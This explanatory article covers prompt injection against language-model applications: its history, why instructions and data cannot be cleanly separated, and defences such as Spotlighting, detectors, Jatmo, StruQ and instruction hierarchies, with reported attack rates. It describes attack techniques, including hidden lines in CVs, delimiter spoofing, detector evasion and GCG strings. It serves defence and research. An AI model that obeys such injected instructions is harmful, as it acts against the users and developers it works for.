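# Prompt injection: the attempts to separate instructions from data, and why progress is hard to judge from outside

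## What prompt injection is and why it happens

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. An attacker puts an instruction into text that the model should only process, such as an email it has to summarise, and the model follows the instruction. The attack needs no access to the model and often no programming. It works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel, and has no built-in way to tell them apart.

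Prompt injection became publicly known in 2022, and researchers have since proposed many fixes. Some are meant to make the model better at recognising instructions it should ignore. Others use ordinary software to limit the damage when the model gets this wrong. So far, these fixes have made attacks harder or less harmful but have not eliminated them.

### One CV, from file to score

David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a simple example. A recruiter uses an AI assistant to score CVs. The software sends the model each CV along with the same request, written by the developer, to score whether the CV meets the requirements. One candidate has added a line to their CV, invisible to a human reader, with an instruction to approve the CV for interview.

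The software first extracts the text from the file, including the hidden line, because whatever hid it on the page is not carried over. It then adds the CV text after the request to make one long string. A tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model receives these numbers as a single sequence.

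The model's whole job is to continue that row. Write r1 to rm for the tokens of the request and c1 to cn for the tokens of the CV. The model computes

P(next token | r1, …, rm, c1, …, cn)

which is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given everything that came before. The software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The letters r and c are only a convenience for the reader. The model gets one list, and nothing in the calculation requires it to handle the second part differently from the first.

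Converting text to numbers doesn't separate instructions from data either. A model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of values it can calculate with. A conventional model has just one such vector per token (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025, *ASIDE*), so the word "interview" starts out identical in the recruiter's request and in the candidate's hidden line. The model also has information about each token's position, but position doesn't show who wrote the token. The model has to infer from context whether a word belongs to an instruction or to a document, and it learns to do this, more or less well, during training.

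The CV is supposed to affect the score, so having the model ignore it would not help. A line about ten years in accounting should raise the score and the hidden line should not, but both are sentences in the same document that bear on the same decision. The developer wants the model to use the CV as evidence and never as a command. That distinction depends on meaning, so the model has to make it anew for every document. It may do so correctly nearly every time, but a single mistake is enough for the candidate's hidden line to work.

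### Role tags

Developers do label the parts of a conversation. A chat application stores it as a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and some content. Hugging Face makes a widely used library for running open models, and its guide *Chat templates* explains that the library converts this list into one token sequence, usually with tags to show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. The model receives these tags as tokens in the sequence, like everything else.

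A tag's meaning is a convention that each model learns in training, which makes certain continuations likely after the tag. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models that use different tags even though both were made from the same base model, Mistral-7B, and warns that using the wrong tags drastically reduces performance. If a developer leaves out the tag that opens the model's own turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

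OpenAI (2025) published a more elaborate scheme for its downloadable gpt-oss models. It has five roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority when instructions conflict: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The tool role is for text returned by a web search or another program. Special token 200006 opens every message, and 200007 closes it. Ordinary writing doesn't need these tokens, so a careful developer can stop outsiders from forging the tags. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, explain what the labels should convey. A user tag marks outside, possibly hostile text that needs a response, while a tool tag marks outside content that the model should consider but never obey.

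The recruiter's developer could therefore put the request in a developer message and the CV in a tool message, and a model with the right training would be less likely to follow the hidden line. How much less likely depends on the training, because the model learns the order of priority and the tags do not enforce it. Similarly, OpenAI concedes that a developer message specifying the layout of an answer influences the model but does not guarantee the result. A developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the layout with separate code while the model is generating. Ye and colleagues go further and argue that models infer who is speaking largely from how a text sounds, even when the tag indicates a different speaker.

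### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated users' code into a form the machine could run, collected statistics on how people used the programming language. The engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save these statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

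The code had been correct when it was written, but Hardy thought the compiler was at fault because it worked with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory, and had no way to keep them apart. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and write debugging output only through another, which the user had to supply. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

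The CV assistant is a deputy of the same kind. The recruiter can put people on the interview list. The candidate cannot, but can write words that steer a program acting with the recruiter's authority. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler opened each file with a separate request, so engineers could attach the right permission to each one. In a language model, the recruiter's words and the candidate's words go into one calculation, and no step records on whose behalf the model chose the next token. David C concludes that developers can lower the likelihood and the impact of an attack but may never be able to rule it out. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, it may not be a good use for a language model. This is one specialist's judgement about current models, not a proof, though it follows closely from how they work.

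### How the attack got its name

Preamble, an AI security company, privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI months before the public heard of it. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about the weakness in GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour, and Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events and says Jon Cefalu made the report.

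By then Riley Goodside had shown the attack in public. On 11 September he posted examples in which he asked GPT-3 to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed it. Goodside then added a warning to his request, saying that the text might contain tricks and that the model must translate it regardless, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction in the passage.

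The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, a long-familiar attack on databases. Willison considered this a security hole because companies were already building products by adding their customers' text to a prewritten prompt. On 15 September a recruitment start-up released one such product, a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work, and strangers quickly got it to repeat its own instructions. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the name earlier, on 13 May 2022.

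### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In those early cases, the attacker was the person typing. This is direct prompt injection, and its target is usually whoever built the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this form, a third party places text where somebody else's model will read it. The target is the person using the model, who may never see the text. The CV is an example, since the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's assistant.

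Greshake and colleagues described several ways for injected instructions to reach a model. An attacker can publish them on a web page that a search will retrieve, send them in an email, place them in a code repository, or trick users into pasting them in. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, their own test applications, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever page a user had open in the browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They argued that when a model processes retrieved material, it is much like running untrusted code.

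Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often mix up the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for instance by producing content that it has learned to refuse, and no third party is involved. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves this test.

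The distinction matters for defence because a jailbreak usually asks for something objectionable, so a model can learn to recognise the request by its content. The hidden line asks for a candidate to be approved for interview, which the recruiter might ask for several times a day, so the only thing wrong with it is who wrote it. The terms are still not used consistently. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as the system prompt, so success rates from different publications do not always cover the same attacks.

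### Why agents raised the stakes

In 2022 a successful injection did little harm. According to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI*, models then had no connection to outside networks, no access to sensitive company databases and no control over anyone's computer. An attacker could do little more than get them to produce prohibited text or spoil a simple classification task.

Prompt injection can do more damage when the language model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, imagined an assistant that reads and replies to its owner's email. Anyone who knows the owner's address could then email the assistant and tell it to forward private messages. Willison insisted that this is an attack on applications, not on models, and the damage does depend mostly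 on what the developer has connected. If the CV assistant can only return a score, the worst outcome is an undeserved interview. If it is also connected to the recruiter's mailbox and the folder of applications, one candidate could use a hidden line to request everyone else's CV. David C advises assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Willison, in his running series *Prompt injection*, warns above all against agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world.

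Models have become harder to mislead with crude orders like Goodside's. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, all but one of the models they tested followed it in at most 2 per cent of attempts. A better-disguised version worked more than half the time.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, puts prompt injection first among the risks to applications that use language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition of that list in August, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), injection has now ranked first for three years running. The ranking mainly reflects professional opinion. Cyber Security News reported that practitioners' votes made up roughly 75 per cent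 of the weighting, and data from 7,714 incidents made up the other 25. On incident counts alone, injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the count understates the risk. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways to attack, and a public database of incidents cannot show which explanation is correct.

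## Why an obvious fix keeps being suggested

Prompt injection resembles problems that programmers have already solved, so people who hear about it often propose a familiar solution. David C writes that many security professionals with web application experience assume it works like SQL injection. Cal Paterson (2026), in *"Disregard that!" attacks*, describes managers who expect "more robust" prompts to fix it. In March 2026, commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed giving a model one trusted and one untrusted input window. In a thread there that June, others proposed tokens in two colours and a second model to supervise the first, and one commenter thought role tags had already solved the problem. The evidence that these ideas keep returning comes from testimony and discussion threads, so it doesn't show how common each idea is or how many people still believe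 in it after hearing the objections.

Most of the suggested fixes help a little. Their limits are easiest to understand by starting with the two older problems behind them.

### Two problems that engineers did solve

SQL is a language for querying databases. SQL injection becomes possible when a program builds a query by joining fixed SQL to something a visitor typed, such as a username. The database engine parses the combined string to work out which parts are commands and which are values. If part of what the visitor typed reads as SQL, the engine runs that part as a command.

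A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the username belongs, and sends the username separately. The engine parses the query with the placeholder still in it, then only compares the username with the names in a table. Because it never parses the username as code, nothing the visitor types can become a command.

Willison asked for the same thing in the 2022 post that proposed the name "prompt injection". He wanted to call GPT-3 with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another. A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted two such parameters, but injections in the data still worked on it. In April 2023 Willison added that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, "if not impossible", to build on the current architecture.

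The other precedent comes from the telephone network, as the security technologist Bruce Schneier recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024). In the 1960s, AT&T sent commands to its switches as audible tones, on the same path as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a phone hacker named John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but this only stopped particular tricks. The fraud became impossible when the network adopted Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that sends commands on a separate channel from voices.

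Both repairs worked because the machine could do its job without interpreting the data. A database can look up a username and a telephone switch can carry a conversation without processing what either means, but a language model has to interpret a CV to score it. Schneier therefore thinks the telephone remedy can't be applied to language models, because they are useful only if data can influence their behaviour. He calls this influence self-modification. The term is loose, since reading a document doesn't change a model's trained weights, but his argument only requires that the document change what the model computes next, which it does.

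Willison's *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) quotes the programmer glyph on why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. SQL injection is a mistake in syntax, so correcting the syntax removes it. Prompt injection can't be corrected this way because ordinary language has no formal syntax that separates an order from a sentence about an order.

### Firmer instructions

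The simplest suggestion is to tell the model to ignore any other instructions it comes across. Models do follow instructions, and a developer can try this in a minute. The warning has some effect because it is part of the text the model continues, so it changes the probabilities of what comes next. But the attacker's text changes them too. Only what the model learned in training can make it give the warning priority, and the attacker can write text with such warnings in mind. A warning of this kind failed as early as September 2022, when Goodside tried it on GPT-3.

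Paterson gives the example of a phone company's chatbot that can text customers. The developer adds a rule against listening to scammers, and the attacker responds with a more dramatic story about why the message must go out. They can go on like this indefinitely. Other developers move their own instruction to the end of the prompt, after the untrusted text, so that it takes precedence. In *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI* (2022), Willison objects that although it is easy to think of an example where this works, it is often just as easy to think of an attack that gets round it.

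A developer can't settle the matter by testing either. Automated tests cover only the phrasings somebody thought of, but attackers can use any sentence in any human language. Willison adds that testing has to start again with every new version of the model, which may interpret the same prompt differently.

### The delimiter demonstration of May 2023

Delimiters are marks, such as a row of quotation marks, that show where the untrusted text begins and ends. In spring 2023, Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng recommended them as a defence against prompt injection in *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a video course they presented in partnership with OpenAI. For many developers, this was close to official advice. In their example, they asked the model to summarise a delimited text that quoted someone giving an instruction to do something else. They said that because of the delimiters, the model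 "kind of knows" that it should summarise these instructions and not follow them.

Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, tried the example, and it appeared to work. The model produced a good summary, which stated that the speaker had changed the instructions. Willison then tried a text that included the delimiters themselves, and the model followed the injected instruction. A developer could fix that by removing delimiters from incoming text or by choosing random ones each time. But the model also followed the injected instruction in a text that did not use the delimiters and differed from the original only in its wording.

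The course's test gave a correct result for the text it used. It persuaded people because the model's answer looked like evidence of a general ability to tell quoted instructions from real ones. But it showed only that the model had resisted one text, chosen by somebody explaining the defence. A defence has to hold against texts chosen by somebody trying to break it, which a quick trial doesn't test. The same thing had happened in September 2022, when Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text in quotation marks in JSON, a standard data format. The first trial looked promising, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a text that still got through.

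A model can identify which part of its input is data when asked, yet still follow instructions in that data when doing a task. *Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, on pnote.eu, gives one example from a small experiment. Przemek asked a model to check the grammar of a message between triple quotation marks, and partway through, the message asked for something else. The model did what the message asked. Przemek then showed a model the whole input and asked which part was the user's instruction and which part was the data, and it answered correctly.

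Stricter formats don't prevent prompt injection. A developer could state how many bytes the data contains and add a checksum, and ordinary software could use these to find exactly where the data ends. But the model receives the length and checksum as more tokens and doesn't run that check. Accepting only structured input, with a fixed set of fields, doesn't help either if one of the fields holds a customer's question. Paterson points out that this field is free text, and handling free text is the reason for using a language model.

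Marking the data is still worth doing. David C recommends it as one way to make attacks harder, and says even simple XML tags can help. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Microsoft's researchers marked external text more thoroughly and reported that the attack success rate fell from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent in their own tests.

### Tokens that outsiders cannot type

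Attackers can type ordinary delimiters, so a natural improvement is to use markers they can't type, like the role tags of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. According to HiddenLayer, an AI security company, such special tokens usually have numbers outside the range for ordinary text, and software handles the conversation's structure in a separate step.

A careful developer can therefore prevent forgery, which critics sometimes overlook. Barath Raghavan and Schneier write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges" in language models. Reserved tokens are such a mechanism, but they don't enforce the privileges they mark. A database engine's code prevents it from treating a placeholder's value as a command, whereas only training makes a language model treat the text after a reserved token, or any role tag, differently. A commenter in the June 2026 thread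 compared reserved tokens to highlighting parts of a document in different colours, which the right words may still outweigh.

In the March thread on Hacker News, a commenter called martijnvds asked whether a special token would still allow attacks like those on the old telephone network, since it travels in the same channel as the data. The comparison is only half right, because phone hackers could produce AT&T's control tone, whereas an attacker can't produce a properly protected token. But the attacker may not need the token, since a language model can respond to any sentence, while AT&T's switches responded only to tones.

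Role tags have raised the same hopes. The Labworks blog post *ChatML* presented OpenAI's early role format as a possible way to end prompt injection, although its author could still get the model to reveal the developer's prompt. Include Security's *Improving LLM Security Against Prompt Injection* (2024) considered separate roles safer than joining all the text in one prompt. But in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that separate roles were not enough. They wrote that models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, and they proposed training models to rank these sources. In June 2026 the commenter who considered the problem solved said current models were "pretty excellent" at following these divisions, and another replied that this was not the same as perfect.

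### More AI

If one model misses an attack, a second might catch it by inspecting the document before the main model reads it, or the answer before anyone acts on it. This is attractive because language models are good at classifying text, and they recognise rephrased attacks that a list of forbidden phrases would miss. David C warns against such lists because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

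Willison objected to the idea within a week of naming the attack. The second model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can give it instructions too. Marco Buono had already shown this with a text containing one instruction for the main model and another for the detector, which then reported no injection. In the June 2026 thread, the commenter who proposed a supervising model thought customers would have no way to send it information. Others replied that it would have to read the first model's output, which the attacker may have shaped.

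Willison's next objection is that filters also block legitimate text. Early web forums tried to stop attacks by removing anything that looked like an HTML tag, so users couldn't discuss HTML there. Similarly, a translation service that rejects suspected injections can't translate an article about prompt injection.

The most general objection is that security needs certainty. If a developer makes a mistake in handling SQL, an attack may get through, but the developer then knows what to correct and that the correction will work. Adding another model gives no such assurance, and Willison considers a defence that works 99 per cent of the time "no good" against people who are looking for the remaining 1 per cent. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a detector misses each attempt with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through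 is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and 95 per cent for 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better than this.

But the calculation leaves out the risk attackers take when they fail. David C recommends keeping logs partly because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and a series of failures can give them away. It also matters how much damage a successful attack can do. Willison accepted in 2022 that 95 per cent might be good enough for some applications, for example where a user who types something malicious only gets a strange answer in private. A second model that can only approve or reject also adds little danger of its own and forces the attacker to get past two models. It therefore makes sense as an extra obstacle, though it is a mistake to give an agent more power because the detector is there.

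### A separate channel for instructions

The suggestion closest to both analogies is to give instructions their own channel. In 2022 Willison wrote that clear, enforced separation was the only approach that seemed trustworthy, and sketched an interface with one field for instructions and another for input. In August 2024 Willison added that most companies now offered a system prompt, which resembles that interface, but that it had not proved fully reliable.

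Giving a model separate inputs for instructions and data is easier than controlling how the data affects its answer. The telephone network could cut the voice channel off from the switches completely, but a document has to influence the model's answer. When a model scores a job applicant, for example, the CV has to affect the score. The right kind of influence depends on the task.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review that contains a sentence worded as an instruction. A model asked to translate the review should translate that sentence along with the rest. A model asked to summarise several reviews may leave the sentence out, but must not let it control the summary. A rule that removes every instruction from the data would therefore leave the translation incomplete.

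Hermon and colleagues built 1,168 test cases to measure this problem. In one, the model has to list all the universities mentioned in a text, and they inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California". A model that treats the question as data adds Stanford to the list, and a model that ignores it lists only the other universities. Ordinary tests count the last two results as equally secure, although leaving out Stanford gets the task wrong.

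None of the 48 combinations of models, settings and defences tested did well at both keeping the inserted text and not obeying it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, kept the text in 96.5 per cent of cases but avoided obeying it in only 47.8 per cent. With a defence called SecAlign, the same model avoided obeying the text in 99.3 per cent of cases but kept it in 71.0 per cent. The inserted questions were fixed in advance, so these results are weak evidence of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker. They do show that some of the security in current defences comes from ignoring material the user needed.

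Some legitimate tasks require the model to follow instructions in a document. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the project's guide, or to deal with the requests in a colleague's email. Even a rule that the developer always outranks the data would cause trouble. A commenter in the March 2026 thread imagined a system prompt that orders the assistant to deploy some software, and an incoming message with evidence that this would cause an outage. The assistant should stop if the evidence is genuine, but go ahead if an attacker invented it. The message arrives through the same channel in both cases, so the assistant can't decide what to do from the channel alone.

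### One model for one task

This difficulty mostly disappears if the model performs only one task. *Jatmo* (Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, 2023) is designed to remove two causes of prompt injection: instructions and data share a channel, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear in the input. An ordinary application gives a general-purpose model M a fixed prompt P and a document D, and computes M(P + D). Jatmo trains a new model F for that one prompt and computes F(D), so the prompt is no longer part of the input.

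To make F, the developer collects harmless sample documents and has a general model, here GPT-3.5-Turbo, perform the task on each. The developer then trains a base model on the pairs of documents and answers. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. From the pairs it learns, for instance, to produce a summary when given a set of product reviews.

Piet and colleagues tested seven tasks, including translation, summarising news and identifying toxic comments. With about 400 training examples per task, the Jatmo models came within 2 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's quality. The researchers used ten attacks from a public contest and three that they wrote for each task, and placed each one at the start, middle and end of the input. The best attacks succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but less than 0.5 per cent against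 the Jatmo models. Two attacks succeeded across 23,400 attacked inputs. An attack counted as a success only if the model's answer contained nothing but the attacker's word. This rule undercounts partial successes, but the researchers found only four when they checked 3,900 answers by hand.

A later test, in Suri and McCrae's *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), was less favourable. Suri and McCrae trained three small open models in the Jatmo style to summarise reviews, then tested them with 72 attack texts for each of two goals. On average, attacks succeeded about 10, 11 and 25 per cent of the time on the three models, compared with 100 per cent on a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on the same data. Suri and McCrae suggest that base models partly learn to follow instructions from the tutorials and how-to pages in their training text. If so, choosing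 a base model weakens the second cause of injection but doesn't remove it.

In these results, the models that wrote better summaries were also easier to attack. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison with GPT-3.5-Turbo is uneven because GPT-3.5 had written the reference summaries. All three were also much worse at the task than the models in the original study, so this is not a direct replication. Still, an attack success rate of 25 per cent means that nobody should assume a single-task model is safe without testing it.

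This approach makes sense for a large class of software. The CV assistant does the same job every day, and a model trained only to turn CVs into scores would be unlikely to treat the hidden line as an order. The line might still affect the score, as any sentence in the CV might, but it could not so easily switch the model to a different task. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan recommend a similar approach for a drive-through restaurant, where a model trained narrowly on food orders would pass everything else to a manager.

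Jatmo's flexibility is limited because each prompt needs its own trained model. Piet and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for chat, where people use most prompts only once. Jatmo also needs access to base models, which AI companies were already offering less often in 2023. When a commenter in the March 2026 thread reported success with a similar method, another replied that it doesn't suit the applications people worry about. Those applications need a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks and use tools.

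### Whether a new architecture could do better

The remaining hope is a general-purpose model with a different design. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make the most formal case against the present one. They ask how reliably anyone could tell whether a piece of text came from the developer or an outsider by looking only at the model's internal representation of it. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

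½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the representations from the two sources differ. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap, so the error can be zero only if there is no overlap. When the model first looks up its tokens, there is plenty. In three models' vocabularies, between 62 and 82 per cent of the tokens found in a collection of system prompts also occurred in users' messages, and each token has the same vector in both. For the later layers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and support this with measurements on one small model.

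The second part of their argument is that a developer can train a model on only a finite number of phrasings, while an attacker can produce endless variations with the same meaning. Correct behaviour on the phrasings used in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model of this kind can't guarantee by itself that it will prevent every prompt injection.

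This result is about guarantees, and it doesn't prove that every such model has a weakness an attacker could find in practice. In the paper's own small experiment, both models refused all five attacks. Schneier and Raghavan are more cautious about whether a model with a single channel could ever be immune, and write "We honestly don't know".

Pant and colleagues also exclude from their theorem models that process instructions and data in separate encoders, models that structurally prevent outside text from reaching certain decisions, and systems in which a separate program authorises each action. No proof shows that these designs must fail, and some researchers have already built models with partial separation. In the June 2026 thread on Hacker News, a commenter called airstrike argued that today's design became standard because it runs well on current hardware, and that it would be hard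 to claim nothing better exists.

The replies were mostly about cost. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, which isn't labelled as instructions or data. One commenter said that curating it by hand would cost a trillion dollars, but gave no calculation, and the proposal for coloured tokens in the same thread suggests a cheaper way. Each token would have a red version for instructions and a blue version for data. The model would learn language from internet text, all of it blue, and would see red tokens only in the much smaller stage of training that follows. Developers already teach role tags at that stage, and *StruQ*, by Chen, Piet and colleagues, separates prompts from data in a related way. The lack of labelled text may therefore be less of an obstacle than it sounds.

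The harder problem is what the model does with the colours. The commenter wanted to train it to ignore instructions in blue, which would again produce a learned habit and no guarantee. A guarantee would require a design in which blue text cannot affect certain outputs at all, and somebody would have to decide which outputs those are. This is simple for the CV assistant, because the CV should affect only the score, but it is harder for a general assistant. Another commenter gave the example of an assistant that has to look at a calendar and book a restaurant for a lunch meeting that everyone likes and nobody has to travel far to reach. Other people wrote much of what the assistant needs to read, and their words have to affect what it books.

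## Fixes inside the model and what their designers reported

Researchers have not yet built a general-purpose model with a guarantee of that kind. Existing fixes make a model less likely to follow instructions in the data. Some mark more clearly where each piece of text came from, and others train the model harder to respect those marks. Most of the evidence comes from the designers, who chose the models, the attacks and what counted as a successful attack. A defence with a 2 per cent attack success rate in one paper may therefore be no better than one with 8 per cent in another. Comparisons within a paper are more informative, and so are the attacks that still succeeded.

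### Marking the whole document

Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in March 2024, needs no training. The developer's software changes the external text before the model reads it. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the changed text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* describes three versions. The simplest puts delimiters around the document. Datamarking marks the whole text by replacing every space with a special character. Encoding converts the document into a format such as base64, which looks like random characters but which a capable model can read.

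The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so a summary that mentioned the keyword didn't count. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, while delimiters halved the success rate from about 60 per cent. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 per cent when the model summarised documents and 8.0 per cent when it answered questions about them. Encoding reduced these rates to 0.0 and 1.8 per cent.

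Datamarking did not harm performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, and the researchers recommended it only for models as capable as GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lowest attack success rates therefore came from a method they advised against using with it. Some of that protection may even come from the model's decoding errors, since it can't follow an instruction that it fails to decode.

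The researchers also put a few examples of attacks, with the correct responses, in the system prompt. This brought the attack success rate below 5 per cent, but the researchers didn't trust the result. They had drawn both the examples and the test attacks from what they already knew about attacks, so the model might have done well only because the test attacks resembled the examples. The same doubt applies to every defence that learns from examples.

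Spotlighting's designers admitted that they didn't clearly understand why it works. Google's researchers later tested a version that inserts a marker into emails every eight characters. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they reported that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, and they expected it to work less well in some languages. If this is right, the markers protect the model more by garbling certain phrases than by showing it who wrote the text.

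### Detectors

A detector screens incoming text and leaves the main model unchanged. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the application returns a fixed refusal if the detector finds an injection and otherwise lets the main model answer normally. Meta's PromptGuard (2024) and the later DataSentinel and PIGuard work this way. Detectors are among the easiest defences to adopt because developers can add them to commercial models they cannot retrain.

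Detectors also block some legitimate text. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector could stop every attack by flagging every document.

Detectors also have to check each input quickly, so developers tend to use a smaller model than the one being protected. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), attackers can exploit this by hiding an instruction in a form that the main model can work out but the detector can't. A detector as capable as the main model would close this gap but make every request slower and more expensive. Geng and colleagues add that several detectors did well in their designers' tests but worse in later ones.

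### Training a model to respect the boundary

Jatmo's models resisted injections well, but each could do only one task. In *StruQ*, from February 2024, Chen and colleagues tried to get similar resistance from a model that can follow any instruction. A program using StruQ sends the prompt and the data separately. Ordinary software then puts reserved tokens around each part and deletes anything in the data that would turn into one of those tokens. StruQ trains the model to act on these tokens, whereas Spotlighting relies on the model understanding an explanation of its marks.

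Training starts with a base model and an ordinary collection of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer and sometimes data. Chen and colleagues left half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, they added an instruction from another example to the end of any data. Sometimes they also put a fake answer before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task. The correct answer was always the answer to the original instruction.

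This method depends on a model that has learned to ignore sample injections also ignoring injections unlike the samples. The model could easily learn to ignore only the samples' style of instruction, rather than any instruction in the data. Chen and colleagues suspected that this had happened with BIPIA, an earlier defence whose designers wrote their injected instructions specially for training. When Chen and colleagues reproduced BIPIA, a simple attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time on BIPIA's own test set and 54 per cent on StruQ's. In StruQ, the real and injected instructions come from the same collection, so the model has to rely on where an instruction appears to tell them apart.

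StruQ's designers tested it on two open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, with 208 examples in which the attacker wanted the model to print a fixed word. Handwritten attacks succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time on the undefended models and at most 2 per cent on the defended ones. On Llama-7B, defences that only changed the prompt, such as reminders and delimiters, still let the strongest handwritten attack succeed between 39 and 85 per cent of the time. The defended models were about as useful as before. The designers used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with those of an older model, and with the defence Llama's win rate rose from 67.2 to 67.6 per cent while Mistral's fell from 80.0 to 78.7.

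StruQ did much worse against attacks that a program had tailored to each example. In one method, a second language model writes and revises the injected text. This succeeded 9 per cent of the time on Llama and 36 per cent on Mistral. Another method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target model's internal calculations to find a seemingly meaningless string of tokens that makes the attack work. It succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral.

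Both methods need over a hundred times as much computation as the handwritten attacks. GCG also needs a copy of the model, which someone attacking a commercial service normally doesn't have. Even so, Chen and colleagues concluded that StruQ's training did not fully generalise to carefully optimised attacks.

### Ranking the sources

StruQ distinguishes only between prompt and data. In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow an "instruction hierarchy" with four levels, from highest to lowest: system messages, user messages, the model's own output, and results from tools such as web search. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car salesman bot should speak Spanish if a user asks, but should not become a gardening adviser.

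Wallace and colleagues therefore needed two kinds of training data. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't continue. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting. They trained another model to write injections that confused the original model, and placed these injections in search results.

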